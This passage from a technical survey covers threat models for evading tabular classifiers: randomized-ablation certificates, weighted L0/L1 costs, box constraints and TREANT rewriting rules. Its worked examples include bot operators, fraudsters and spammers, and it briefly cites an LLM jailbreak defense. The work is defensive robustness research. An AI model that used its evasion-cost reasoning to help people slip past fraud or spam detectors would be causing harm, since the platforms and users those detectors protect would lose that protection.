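Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use a single model instead of a group of models. They keep a random subset of the features, replace the rest with a marker for missing values, and record the model's prediction. They repeat this many times and return the most frequent prediction. An attacker who changes a few features affects only the subsets that contain at least one of them.

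With d features, of which s remain visible each time, the share of subsets that contain at least one of k changed features is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. If p is the share of subsets that give the winning class, the attacker can lower p by at most Δ. The prediction therefore stands if p − Δ is greater than one half.

For a table with 20 features and 4 visible at a time, Δ is 0.20 for one change, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. If 90 percent of subsets agree, the prediction is certified against two changes, since 0.90 − 0.37 = 0.53, which is above 0.5. Three changes cannot be certified even if all subsets agree, since 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Splitting the features into five separate groups of four gives the same limit, because a 5 to 0 vote gives k = 2.

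Levine and Feizi tested the method on images, counting each pixel as one feature even when it holds three colour values. They report the median certificate, the largest k for which at least half of all test images are classified correctly and have a certificate of at least k. It was 8 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits), 7 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 16 on ImageNet (larger photographs), with accuracies on unaltered images of 96.7, 78.3 and 61.0 percent. Each certificate holds with 95 percent confidence rather than certainty, because they estimate p from 10,000 random subsets. On a sample of MNIST images, the attack they tried had to change a median of 31 pixels, so an attacker may need to change many more pixels than the certified 8.

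Hammoudeh and Lowd compared separate feature groups with a later version of randomized ablation that has a tighter analysis. Two of their datasets, Weather and Ames, are tabular. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature on Weather, or within 15 percent of the house's price on Ames.

| Dataset | Features | Separate groups: median certificate (accuracy) | Randomized ablation: median certificate (accuracy) |
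|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 4 (76.1%) | 1 (75.2%) |
| Ames | 352 | 3 (65.5%) | 1 (67.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 (62.4%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 (87.2%) | 10 (93.1%) |

On the tabular data, Hammoudeh and Lowd used boosted trees for the groups and linear models for ablation, which generally doesn't work with trees. That favours the groups, but the groups still did better when they used linear models too. The groups are also much faster, since certifying a Weather prediction takes 21 model evaluations instead of up to 100,000. Their certificates hold with certainty. However, the groups reduce ordinary accuracy. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned them for a median certificate of only 1, accuracy rose to 85.3 percent on Weather and 84.6 percent on Ames.

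Recent work on poisoning gives a reason to test whether splitting helps at all. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies ensembles that split the training rows, not the features. It finds that a single model trained on all the data, when certified with an exact method, has much higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. The result may not carry over to feature groups, but it shows that a low certificate can result from the splitting as well as the data.

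Other successors change which features the budget counts. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts randomized ablation to text and counts changes only among the words an attacker can alter. A tabular version could keep the features the attacker cannot change visible in every subset, which would give the model more information without helping the attacker.

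*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses L0 only for categorical features and limits numeric changes by their L2 distance. In a small test on the Adult census data, it certified more than 30 percent of predictions at an L2 distance of up to 1.9 when the attacker could not change any categories. With two category changes allowed, it certified none beyond 0.75. This split prevents unlimited numeric changes, but the modeler again has to choose units for the numeric features.

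## Limiting the total amount of change: the L1 attacker

An L1 attacker pays for each feature in proportion to how far it moves, and the sum of these payments must stay within the budget. Lowd and Meek call this a linear cost function:

c(x, x′) = Σ p_i · |x′_i − x_i|.

Here p_i is the price of feature i, which Lowd and Meek describe in a poster on their paper as the cost of changing the feature by one unit. Every price must be above zero, because otherwise the attacker could change that feature by any amount at no cost. Features the attacker cannot change need no price, since the modeler holds them fixed.

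This cost equals the L1 distance, or sum of absolute changes, after each feature is multiplied by its price. The choice of units doesn't affect what the attacker can do, because when a feature's unit changes, its price changes to match. Dividing each feature by its range R_i also sets a price, 1/R_i, but that price isn't what the change actually costs the attacker.

### What a price per unit can represent

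*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) argues that weighted L1 costs suit many adversarial problems because the cost depends on how far the attacker alters a feature and because attackers care about some features more than others. A companion paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), suggests that a spammer's cost function give a larger weight to a word that is costly to remove, such as the link to the spammer's site. If the filter records only whether each word occurs, L1 equals L0, so this example illustrates only the differences between features, but the size of a change also matters once features are numeric.

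The model fits best when the attacker buys the changes. Suppose a bot operator wants to disguise an account, and the modeler sets the following hypothetical prices.

| Change | Amount | Invented price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More followers | 500 | €0.01 each | €5 |
| Older account | 3 months | €2 per month | €6 |
| Different device | 1 switch | €20 | €20 |
| Total | | | €31 |

This attack exceeds a budget of €30. If the operator adds only 400 followers, the total falls to exactly €30 and the attack is allowed. The operator could also keep the old device and spend the whole budget on 3,000 followers or 15 months of age. An L0 attacker with k = 2 cannot change all three features, even if one of the changes is a single follower. A box constraint that allowed up to 500 followers, three months and one switch would permit the original attack because it does not limit the total cost.

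Working time can also fit an L1 budget if the modeler converts hours into money. Calendar time often doesn't, because waits can overlap. If an account needs three months to reach the right age and two months to collect followers, the operator waits three months, not five. The total wait is then the longest of the individual waits, which is a weighted L-infinity distance.

The modeler also has to check what one unit of a feature is. In the Twitter experiment by Kireev and colleagues, one changeable feature is likes per tweet, with a cost of $0.025. If that is the price of a single like, raising the average by one on an account with 200 tweets takes 200 likes and costs $5. The price per unit would then have to differ between accounts, which their cost model allows.

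Budgets also differ in whether they apply to each input or to a whole dataset. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linear cost for integer features, set separately for each feature of each row, but a single budget covers all the training rows together. It addresses data that changes between training and use, for example when someone rewords a survey question, rather than an attacker. Suppose ten rows each have a minimum evasion cost of 3. A budget of 3 per input is enough to get all ten misclassified, while a shared budget of 3 is enough for only one. The paper's trees gained up to 12.48 percent in worst-case accuracy over ordinary optimal trees, but its budgets are not directly comparable with per-input budgets.

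### Separate prices for raising, lowering and switching

Lowd and Meek's formula gives an increase and a decrease of the same size the same cost. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement. They assume only that the cost is modular, meaning that it is a sum of separate costs for each feature:

c(x, x′) = Σ c_i(x_i, x′_i).

For a numeric feature, they use one price for raising the value and another for lowering it:

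c_i = p_i⁺ · max(x′_i − x_i, 0) + p_i⁻ · max(x_i − x′_i, 0).

Only one of the two terms can be above zero. The bot operator might pay €0.01 for each new follower but only €0.001 for each one removed, since blocking followers is easy to automate. The cost depends only on the original and final values, so an attacker who needs 300 more followers pays for 300, not for buying 500 and removing 200.

Categories have no direction or size, so the modeler sets a price for each switch. For training, Kireev and colleagues replace this list of prices with the halved one-hot distance described earlier:

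c_i = m_i · ½ ‖x′_i − x_i‖₁,

where m_i is the price of the cheapest switch away from the current category. Every complete switch therefore costs m_i. If a different phone costs €20 but imitating a desktop browser costs €5, the formula charges €5 for both.

In their fraud experiment, every changeable feature is a category and each switch has a fixed price, so the total is a weighted L0 cost. Switching the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the payment card $20. Budgets of $1, $3 and $10 allow the same attacks, because each covers the device and the email domain but not the card. A budget of $30 covers all three switches, which together cost $20.30. Raising the budget from $10 to $30, which only adds the option of switching the card, increased their main attack's success rate on correctly classified payments from 45.3 to 56.6 percent, averaged over three classifiers.

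### Why the training cost must not exceed the real cost

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from attacked rows. Kireev and colleagues' search for realistic attacks needs thousands of classifier evaluations for one row, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. They therefore train with PGD, a gradient attack that needs continuous inputs and a simple limit on them.

They replace the real cost c with a relaxed cost c̄ that also applies to rows with fractional categories, and require

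c̄(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′)

for every real attack within the budget. (Here x and x′ stand for both the rows and their encoded versions.) If a real attack costs at most K, its relaxed cost is also at most K, so the relaxed perturbation set contains it. A cost function that overstated some prices would leave real attacks out of training.

The formula for categories meets the condition because it uses the cheapest switch, and the formula for numeric features meets it whenever the real cost is at least the price times the change. The total is a sum, so each feature can be checked separately. But the guarantee covers only the prices the modeler entered. If the cheapest phone costs €8 and the modeler entered €20, the relaxed cost can still be too high.

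The relaxed set also contains rows that nobody can submit. With a budget of $10, a fraudster cannot buy a $20 card, but the relaxed attacker can make half the switch and turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). Training with budgets of $1, $3 and $10 therefore prepares the classifier for different attacks, even though the real attacker can do the same things with all three. Training the classifier to resist impossible rows may reduce its accuracy without making any real attack harder.

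A $30 budget makes defense harder because the attacker can set all three features freely. Kireev and colleagues found that training with this budget reduced accuracy so much that it was better to hide the three features from the classifier. Hiding them reduced average accuracy from 75.5 to 68.5 percent but left the attacker nothing to change.

If a classifier gives the correct class throughout the relaxed set, it is robust against every real attack within the budget. Adversarial training alone doesn't prove this robustness, because it uses only the attacks that PGD finds.

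### Returning an attack to the budget

PGD repeatedly moves the row in a direction that increases the classifier's error. If a step exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces the perturbation with the nearest one within the budget, an operation called projection.

The perturbations within the budget form a weighted L1 ball, the set of all delta with Σ p_i |delta_i| ≤ K. The ball is convex, so the average of any two allowed perturbations is also allowed. An L0 budget lacks this property. With k = 1, an attacker can change either the follower count or the account age, but the average of those two perturbations changes both.

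Perez, Ament and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball*, show that a single number λ determines the projection. The algorithm shrinks the change to each feature by λ times its price, and sets it to zero if it would otherwise change sign:

|delta_i| becomes max(|delta_i| − λ p_i, 0).

For example, take three numeric features with prices 1, 2 and 2, a budget of 6, and a PGD step that proposes the changes (6, 5, 1). The proposal costs 6 + 10 + 2 = 18. To find λ, the algorithm sorts the features by change divided by price, which gives 6, 2.5 and 0.5. It then looks for the features that remain above zero, using

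λ = (Σ p_i |delta_i| − K) / Σ p_i²,

with both sums over those features. For the first two features, λ = (6 + 10 − 6) / (1 + 4) = 2. The third feature's ratio of 0.5 is below 2, so its change becomes zero. The result is (4, 1, 0), which costs 4 + 2 = 6.

The sorting method takes time proportional to d log d for d features. Perez and colleagues also give methods that take time proportional to d even in the worst case, and they report projecting a vector of ten million entries in 8 milliseconds. For a table with a few hundred columns, sorting is fast enough, and Kireev and colleagues use it.

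The algorithm needs only a small adjustment when increases and decreases have different costs. Kireev and colleagues prove that the projection never turns a proposed increase into a decrease, or the reverse. The algorithm can therefore use the sign of each proposed change to choose the matching cost, then continue as before.

### Where a price per unit fails

A price per unit ignores set-up fees. Even if a follower shop has a minimum charge of €4, the L1 attacker can buy one follower for a cent. This matters most for inputs close to a threshold in a tree, where a tiny change is enough to evade. The threat model then includes attacks that cost far more in reality, so the classifier looks weaker than it is.

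Bulk discounts cause the opposite error. Suppose 500 followers cost €5 but 10,000 cost €60. At €0.01 each, the larger order would cost €100 in the model, which would exclude an attack that an operator with €60 could afford. The safe choice is the lowest average price over the possible range, here €0.006. This prices 500 followers at €3 instead of €5, but it excludes no real attack.

The cost may also stop growing with the size of the change, as it does when an attacker fakes a location through a virtual private network. This could be true of income in Kireev and colleagues' loan experiment. They assume that an applicant pays $1 for each extra dollar of income, mainly to show that their method can handle numeric features, but they estimate $1,000 for changes that require forged documents or a permanent change of status. If a forged payslip also cost $1,000, an applicant could use one to claim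 an extra $20,000 of income. The model would price that change at $20,000, so even their largest budget, $10,000, would exclude it.

Costs that rise more steeply as the change grows are easier to handle. For credit scores, Kireev and colleagues model piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. They assume that the donor has a perfect score of 1 and that each deal moves the buyer's score halfway towards it. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. With C as the price of one deal, which they set at $10,000 for illustration, the cost of raising a score from x to x′ is

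C · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)).

This cost is not linear in the score, but it is linear in log₂(1 − x), so an ordinary price per unit works again if the analyst stores that value instead. The formula also allows fractions of a deal. By the formula, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 costs about $3,200, but the applicant would have to pay for a whole deal. The formula therefore understates the cost and remains safe for training.

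A harder problem arises when one purchase changes several features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) contrasts attacks on the object itself, such as a PDF file, with models in which the attacker edits the features directly and pays for each edit. In the bot example, the operator pays €6 for three months of age, €5 for 500 followers and €20 for the device, a total of €31, which exceeds the €30 budget. But a seller might offer an account that already has both the age and the followers for €8. The attack then costs €28, which is within the budget. The €31 total is correct only if the operator buys each improvement separately.

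### Adding a fixed charge to the unit price

A modeler can account for set-up fees by giving each feature two prices:

c_i = f_i · 1[delta_i ≠ 0] + p_i · |delta_i|.

Changing feature i adds f_i to the attacker's cost, plus p_i for each unit of change. The total is the weighted L0 cost if every p_i is zero and the weighted L1 cost if every f_i is zero. Yang and Chen write the attacker's cost as a weighted sum of per-feature distances and let the modeler choose the distance. An indicator of change gives L0 and an absolute difference gives L1, so the formula above adds two costs of this form.

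The next table uses invented prices again: €4 plus €0.01 per follower, and €3 plus €2 per month of account age.

| Attack | Fixed charges only (L0) | Unit prices only (L1) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 followers | €4.00 | €0.10 | €4.10 |
| 5,000 followers | €4.00 | €50.00 | €54.00 |
| 100 followers and one month | €7.00 | €3.00 | €10.00 |

With a budget of €5, the L0 attacker can buy 10 or 5,000 followers but cannot change both features. The L1 attacker can make the small change to both features but cannot buy 5,000 followers. The attacker who pays both kinds of charge can afford only the 10 followers. This attacker never pays less for a change than the other two do, so any input robust against one of them is also robust against this attacker at the same budget and prices.

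The simpler models are good enough when realistic changes are much smaller or much larger than the ratio f_i / p_i. For followers the ratio is 400, so the fixed charge equals the total unit price of 400 followers. If realistic attacks involve about 20 followers, the fixed charge makes up nearly all the cost and L0 is a good approximation. If they involve 10,000, L1 is a good approximation because most of the cost comes from the unit prices. For a category or a yes/no feature the distinction disappears, because the attacker pays f_i + p_i for any change.

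The modeler can estimate the unit price and the fixed charge from two price quotes. If a shop charges €9 for 500 followers and €54 for 5,000, the extra 4,500 followers cost €45, so the unit price is €0.01 and the remaining €4 is the fixed charge. The average price per follower falls from 1.8 cents to 1.08 cents, so the formula can also represent a simple bulk discount. If the cost stops growing at some point, the modeler can add a maximum charge.

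The fixed charge makes the perturbation set non-convex, so the fast projection no longer applies directly. For training, the modeler can spread the charge over the largest possible change, R_i, and use a unit price of p_i + f_i / R_i. With R_i = 5,000 followers, this price is €0.0108. It never overstates the cost within the range. The total for 5,000 followers is €54, which is correct, and the total for 500 is €5.40 instead of €9. The formula for categories works the same way. It assigns the full price to a complete switch and a proportional share to a partial switch, which is impossible in practice.

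Separate fixed charges still don't represent the seller who offers age and followers together. The modeler could charge the attacker once for any change within a group of features, which would cover the shared expense of buying a new account. But the attacker could then choose the age and follower count independently, whereas a real buyer has to choose among the accounts on sale. If those combinations matter, the modeler has to list the available accounts with their prices and treat each purchase as a single change.

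## Writing rules for each feature: intervals, prices and a total budget

A modeler doesn't always know enough to set prices. Someone defending a spam filter may not know what a spammer pays for servers, but may know that a new domain name costs less than a new server and have a rough idea of how far the spammer can push each feature. A box constraint needs only this rough idea. It gives each feature its own interval of allowed change:

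A(x) = { x′ in the feasible set : x_i − l_i ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + h_i for every feature i }.

Feature i can fall by at most l_i and rise by at most h_i. Nothing limits the total change, so the attacker can move every feature to the end of its interval at once. If every l_i and h_i has the same value, this is the L-infinity attacker.

The two limits can differ, and both can depend on the feature's original value. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that is hard to change near either end and easier to change in the middle. A value of 0.7 there can move anywhere between 0.45 and 0.90. The limits can also depend on the class of the row, as in another of their examples, which allows no change to benign rows.

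Boxes also make training fast, because an algorithm needs to check only one feature to determine whether the attacker can move a row across a threshold. In the master's thesis *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, Vos (2020) presents an algorithm that lets the user give each feature either a maximum distance or a permitted direction of change. It scores each possible split with a formula instead of a numerical search, and Vos reports that it runs about a hundred times faster than earlier methods.

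### From cost categories to a box

To build their boxes, Chen and colleagues have an expert rank the attacker's cost of raising each feature, and of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high. The expert considers money and whether the change would break the attack or attract attention. Each category allows a change of up to a fixed share of the feature's maximum value, with larger shares for lower-cost categories.

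They tried this on detecting spam links on Twitter, with 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign tweets. Most of the 25 features describe the redirections from the link in a tweet to the final landing page. The table shows five of the features.

| Feature | Cost of lowering it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets made by the account | Negligible | Medium |
| IP addresses in the redirection chain | Low | Negligible |
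| Countries in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| Distance covered by the chain | High | Negligible |
| IP addresses per landing page | Low | High |

Spammers use whatever machines they can get, so they can't easily choose machines that are close together. Using more addresses per landing page requires more "bulletproof" hosting, which tolerates malicious content and costs more.

The training algorithm uses the box whenever it evaluates a threshold. Suppose a feature can rise by 0.12 and fall by 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, a row whose value is between 0.38 and 0.53 could end up on either side. The algorithm puts each of these uncertain rows on the side that makes the split worse, then chooses the split with the best resulting score.

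Chen and colleagues trained 19 models in four families. Within a family, the boxes differ in size but keep the same proportions. In the first family, a negligible-cost feature can move twice as far as a low-cost one and four times as far as a medium-cost one, and high-cost changes are impossible. Each of the other families gives two neighboring cost categories the same limit.

The tests of the models use a total cost instead. For the first family, each unit of change costs 1, 2 or 4 depending on the category, so the total is a weighted L1 cost with separate prices for increases and decreases. An exact attack then finds the lowest-cost evasion for each row.

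| Model | Largest change (negligible, low, medium) | Average cost of cheapest evasion | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.010 | 99.38% | 0.89% |
| M1 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.099 | 98.24% | 2.05% |
| M2 | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.106 | 96.54% | 4.09% |
| M3 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.064 | 96.96% | 4.10% |
| M4 | 0.28, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.043 | 94.38% | 4.25% |
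| M5 | 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.034 | 93.85% | 9.62% |

M2 raised the evasion cost by a factor of 10.6, the largest gain that Chen and colleagues report. M1 raised it by a factor of 9.9 with half as many false positives. Beyond M2, larger boxes made the models easier to evade. In the second family, the smallest box gave the highest evasion cost. The results went up and down in the third, and the cost generally rose with box size only in the fourth. The paper doesn't explain this, but a very large box may let most rows cross almost any threshold on a changeable feature, so that good and bad splits get similar worst-case scores.

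The factor of 10.6 also reflects a difference in model size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and the robust ones had 150 trees of depth up to 24. Boxes based on cost categories did not produce the hardest model to evade. Chen and colleagues also trained models with an older algorithm and the same limit for every feature. With limits of 0.05 and 0.1, these models had evasion costs of 0.133 and 0.156, both higher than M2's, but their false positive rates were 7.27 and 11.96 percent.

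The category boxes did better at lower false positive rates. M6, from the second family, had an evasion cost of 0.104 and a false positive rate of 2.65 percent, compared with 0.080 and 5.49 percent for the uniform model with a limit of 0.03. Since the uniform models also used a different training algorithm, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the boxes.

### Rules with a price per use

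A box cannot describe an attacker who can afford any one of several changes but not all of them together. In *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues describe the attacker with a list of rewriting rules and a total budget K. Each rule has the form

if feature f lies in [a, b], add any v in [delta_l, delta_u] to it, at cost k.

The interval [a, b] is the rule's precondition, and either interval can extend to infinity. The attacker can use the rules in any order and as often as they like until the budget runs out. Each use costs the full k, however small v is.

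Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give two such rules with a budget of 10:

- r1: if feature 1 lies in [0, 10], add any value in [−1, 0], at cost 5.
- r2: if feature 2 lies in [5, 10], add any value in [0, 1], at cost 4.

Suppose the attacker starts from the row (3, 6). These are all the combinations they can afford:

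| Rules used | Cost | Values the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3, 6) |
| r2 once | 4 | Feature 2 up to 7 |
| r1 once | 5 | Feature 1 down to 2 |
| r2 twice | 8 | Feature 2 up to 8 |
| r1 once and r2 once, in either order | 9 | Feature 1 down to 2 and feature 2 up to 7 |
| r1 twice | 10 | Feature 1 down to 1 |

The next table is a map of the whole-number points around (3, 6), with the lowest cost of reaching each one.

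| | Feature 1 = 1 | Feature 1 = 2 | Feature 1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 = 8 | 18, too expensive | 13, too expensive | 8 |
| Feature 2 = 7 | 14, too expensive | 9 | 4 |
| Feature 2 = 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 (start) |

The attacker can reach (1, 6), (2, 7) and (3, 8), but not (1, 7). If fractional values are allowed, the perturbation set is a filled square with opposite corners (2, 6) and (3, 7), plus a line segment from (2, 6) to (1, 6) and another from (3, 7) to (3, 8). This set is neither a box nor convex, since the midpoint of (1, 6) and (2, 7) is (1.5, 6.5), which takes two uses of r1 and one of r2 and costs 14, over the budget. The fast projection onto an L1 ball therefore doesn't work for this attacker.

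When a feature has one rule that allows any change up to a step size s, and its precondition continues to hold, a change of delta costs

k · ⌈|delta| / s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lowering feature 1 by 0.1 costs 5, the same as lowering it by 1, and lowering it by 1.1 costs 10. This suits changes that attackers buy in packs. To represent the bulk discount on followers (500 for €5 or 10,000 for €60), the modeler can write one rule for each pack, so an operator who wants 10,400 followers pays €65.

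The attacker may have to choose the size of each step carefully. In an example by Calzavara and colleagues, a rule with cost 1 adds up to 3 to a feature while it lies in [6, 10]. The feature starts at 9, the budget is 2, and the attacker needs a value above 12. Adding 3 first gives exactly 12, which isn't enough, and the rule no longer applies. Adding 1 first gives 10, which is still in the interval, and adding 3 then gives 13.

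### Writing L0 and L1 as rules

Rules can represent the L0 attacker exactly. Each feature f gets one rule, which lets the attacker add any number to f, whatever its current value, at cost 1. With a budget of K, the attacker can change up to K features by any amount. Using a rule twice costs more and achieves nothing new. For a weighted L0 cost, the rule for feature f costs alpha_f instead of 1.

To approximate L1, the rule lets the attacker change the feature by up to s in either direction at cost s. Calzavara and colleagues note that a small enough s makes the approximation as accurate as the modeler wants. But for any s, a partial step costs as much as a full one. With s = 0.1, for example, a change of 0.22 takes three steps and costs 0.3.

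The extra budget needed to make up for this isn't in *TREANT*, but it follows from the rounding. Rounding a change up to whole steps adds less than s per feature. A perturbation that costs at most K under L1 therefore costs less than K + d · s under the rules, where d is the number of features. For K = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 5, a rule budget of

1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5

is always enough. (The cost must be a multiple of 0.1 and stays below 1.5, so 1.4 would do in this case. Four changes of 0.22 and one of 0.12 add up to 1 and cost exactly 1.4.)

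With a rule budget of 1, the perturbation set omits some attacks that are within the L1 attacker's budget of 1. Raising the rule budget to 1.5 includes all of them, but also adds attacks that exceed the L1 attacker's budget, such as changing a single feature by 1.5. A classifier that is robust against the rules with a budget of 1.5 is therefore also robust against the L1 attacker, but the reverse may not hold.

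A smaller step narrows the gap. With s = 0.01, a budget of 1.05 is enough, but the attacker can then use up to 105 steps instead of 15, so the search for the worst attack may take longer. The step also has to be smaller when there are more features. With 100 features and s = 0.1, the safe budget would be 11, which is far too large to be a useful approximation of 1.

The rules cannot represent an L-infinity attacker, because they always let an attacker spend the whole budget on one feature. Calzavara and colleagues suggest replacing the total budget with a separate budget for each feature, but did not implement this.

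### Whether separate limits can express a total cost

Kireev and colleagues object that independent limits on each feature cannot capture the total cost of an attack. This is true of a box, which consists only of such limits. Suppose the modeler knows the price p_i per unit of change in each feature and sets that feature's limit to K / p_i, the largest change the whole budget K could buy. The box then contains every attack within the budget, but with 25 features, changing every feature to its limit costs 25 times the budget. Dividing each limit by 25 removes the attacks that exceed the budget, but it also excludes any attack that spends more than 4 percent of the budget on one feature.

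The attack on (3, 6) is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that their constraints are as expressive as TREANT's rules. The smallest box that contains everything the attacker can reach also contains (1, 8), which costs 18. The largest box that fits inside the reachable set is the filled square, which leaves out (1, 6) and (3, 8). Letting the limits depend on the row's values changes the size of the box but doesn't add a total budget. Chen and colleagues suggest a budget for each type of cost as future work.

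The objection doesn't apply to TREANT because, although each rule concerns a single feature, the costs of all the rules the attacker applies count toward the same budget. Kireev and colleagues nevertheless list a method by Calzavara and colleagues under per-feature constraints, and their description of its exhaustive attack search suggests that they mean TREANT.

TREANT's attacker fits the cost model that Kireev and colleagues recommend. A rule's precondition depends only on the feature that the rule changes, so changing one feature never affects which rules apply to another. The lowest cost of reaching x′ therefore has the modular form Σ c_i(x_i, x′_i), where c_i is the cost of the cheapest sequence of rules that turns x_i into x′_i.

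### Training trees against a list of rules

TREANT is also the name of the training algorithm that Calzavara and colleagues built for this attacker. For each possible threshold, it finds the rows that the attacker can push to either side. It then chooses the predictions for the two sides that minimize the error when the attacker moves these rows in the most harmful way.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven rows whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A threshold puts the first three rows on the left and the others on the right, but the attacker can move the third row to the right. Ordinary training sets the predictions to −1 on the left and 2 on the right, which gives a sum of squared errors of 2 without an attack and 5 with one. TREANT sets them to −1.5 and 1.6, which limits the error under attack to 3.7.

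More splits can give the attacker new options. In the same example, splitting the right side again without precautions raises the error under attack to 3.75, because the attacker now does more harm by leaving the third row in place than by moving it. TREANT therefore constrains later predictions so that the attack assumed earlier remains at least as harmful as any other. With this constraint, the second split lowers the error to 3.

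The algorithm can train every tree in a random forest this way, each against an attacker who spends the entire budget on that tree alone. This overstates what the attacker can do to the whole forest, so the training is cautious and may reduce ordinary accuracy.

Calzavara and colleagues wrote rules for four datasets:

| Dataset | Permitted changes, with cost per use | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | From never worked to working without pay (1); from divorced or separated to never married (1); occupation to "other service" (1); education down one level (20); capital gain up by at most $2,000 (50); weekly hours up by at most 4 (100) | 30 to 120 |
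| Wine quality | Alcohol up 0.5 percentage points if below 11% (20); residual sugar down 0.25 g/L if above 2 (30); volatile acidity down 0.1 g/L if above 0.25 (30); free sulfur dioxide down 2 g/L if above 25 (50) | 20 to 100 |
| Credit default | August and September repayment delays down one month if at most five (10); September bill down NT$4,000 if between 20,000 and 500,000 (10); credit granted up NT$20,000 if below 200,000 (10) | 10 to 60 |
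| Malware | Add a call to one of three functions (20 each) | 20 to 60 |

They chose the features after looking at each one's importance and the distribution of its values. They say that the rules suggest plausible attacks but serve mainly to test the training methods. The prices are therefore not estimates of what these changes would cost anyone, and the results don't show how secure a real credit model would be.

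The next table gives the ROC AUC under attack at the largest budget, which was also the budget used in training. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive row higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Adversarial boosting adds attacked rows to the training data. Robust trees is the older algorithm that Chen and colleagues used for their uniform limits, and it checks only four possible attacks at each split.

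| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Calzavara and colleagues searched exhaustively for the worst attack on each row, so a weak search doesn't explain these scores. TREANT's advantage is large on the census data and small or absent on the other datasets. Some of its lead over adversarial boosting may come from the type of ensemble, since ordinary random forests were already harder to attack than ordinary boosted trees in these experiments.

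The accuracy results are less favorable. Under the strongest attack, the TREANT forest was 81 percent accurate on the credit data, where always predicting the more common class would be 78 percent accurate. On the malware data, the forest was 95 percent accurate, slightly below the 96 percent for this baseline.

TREANT's scores hardly changed with the attacker's budget. On the wine data, the ROC AUC was 0.82 at a budget of 20 and 0.80 at every budget from 40 to 100. This is partly because the forest made almost no use of residual sugar or volatile acidity, which the attacker could change, although it still relied on alcohol, which the attacker could also change. On the credit data, it largely ignored all the changeable features. TREANT's experiments therefore lack a useful comparison with a forest trained without the changeable features, like the classifiers from which Kireev and colleagues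 hid such features.

### Common errors in writing rules

A rule can allow much larger changes than its description suggests, because the attacker can use it repeatedly. The census rule lowers education by one level at a cost of 20, so an attacker with a budget of 120 can use it six times and lower education by six levels. Similarly, the $2,000 limit on capital gain becomes $4,000 with repeated use.

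A modeler can limit a rule to one use by giving it a precondition that fails afterwards. This works for the malware data, where a rule that turns 0 into 1 no longer applies once the value is 1. It rarely works for numeric features, which need a separate cap on the total change. Raising the rule's price until the budget covers only one use also prevents repetition, but it leaves less budget for other features.

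Another common mistake is to confuse a feature's original value with its current one. Calzavara and colleagues say the wine rule applies if the "original value" of alcohol is below 11 percent, but their formal definition tests the current value before each use. Under the first reading, an attacker with a budget of 100 can apply the rule five times to a wine with 10.5 percent alcohol and raise it to 13 percent. Under the formal definition, the rule stops applying once the value reaches 11 percent, so the attacker cannot get past 11.5 percent. A modeler who means the original value has to write separate rules for each row.

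The precondition also doesn't limit the result. Rule r1 applies to values from 0 to 10 and can lower 0.2 to −0.8, which is impossible if the feature is a count or an amount of money. Changing the precondition to [1, 10] prevents negative values but also stops the attacker from lowering 0.9 to 0. A simpler fix is to state the feature's valid range separately and reject any result outside it. Similarly, a rule that flips a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 should add exactly 1, because the interval [0, 1] would also allow 0.4.

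Writing one rule for each feature works badly when a single action, such as switching cards, changes several features. Separate rules count the cost of that action several times and also let the attacker combine the issuer of one card with the history of another. Calzavara and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work, but their credit rules already have this problem. One rule covers the repayment delays for both August and September, although a formal rule changes only one feature, and the description doesn't make clear whether improving both months costs 10 or 20.

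The modeler should also state which rows the rules apply to. TREANT's experiments let the attacker alter every row, whatever its class, so on the credit data the attacker can also alter the records of customers who pay on time so that the classifier rejects them. If only customers who are likely to default have a reason to cheat, the rules should apply only to their rows.

The modeler can catch many of these errors by working through a few real rows by hand, as with (3, 6). For each row, the modeler lists the combinations of rules that fit the budget and the most extreme values each one produces. Someone who knows the application can then judge whether an attacker could submit those values at that price, and whether the list omits any change an attacker could make within the budget.

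## How the choice of attacker changes the cheapest evasion

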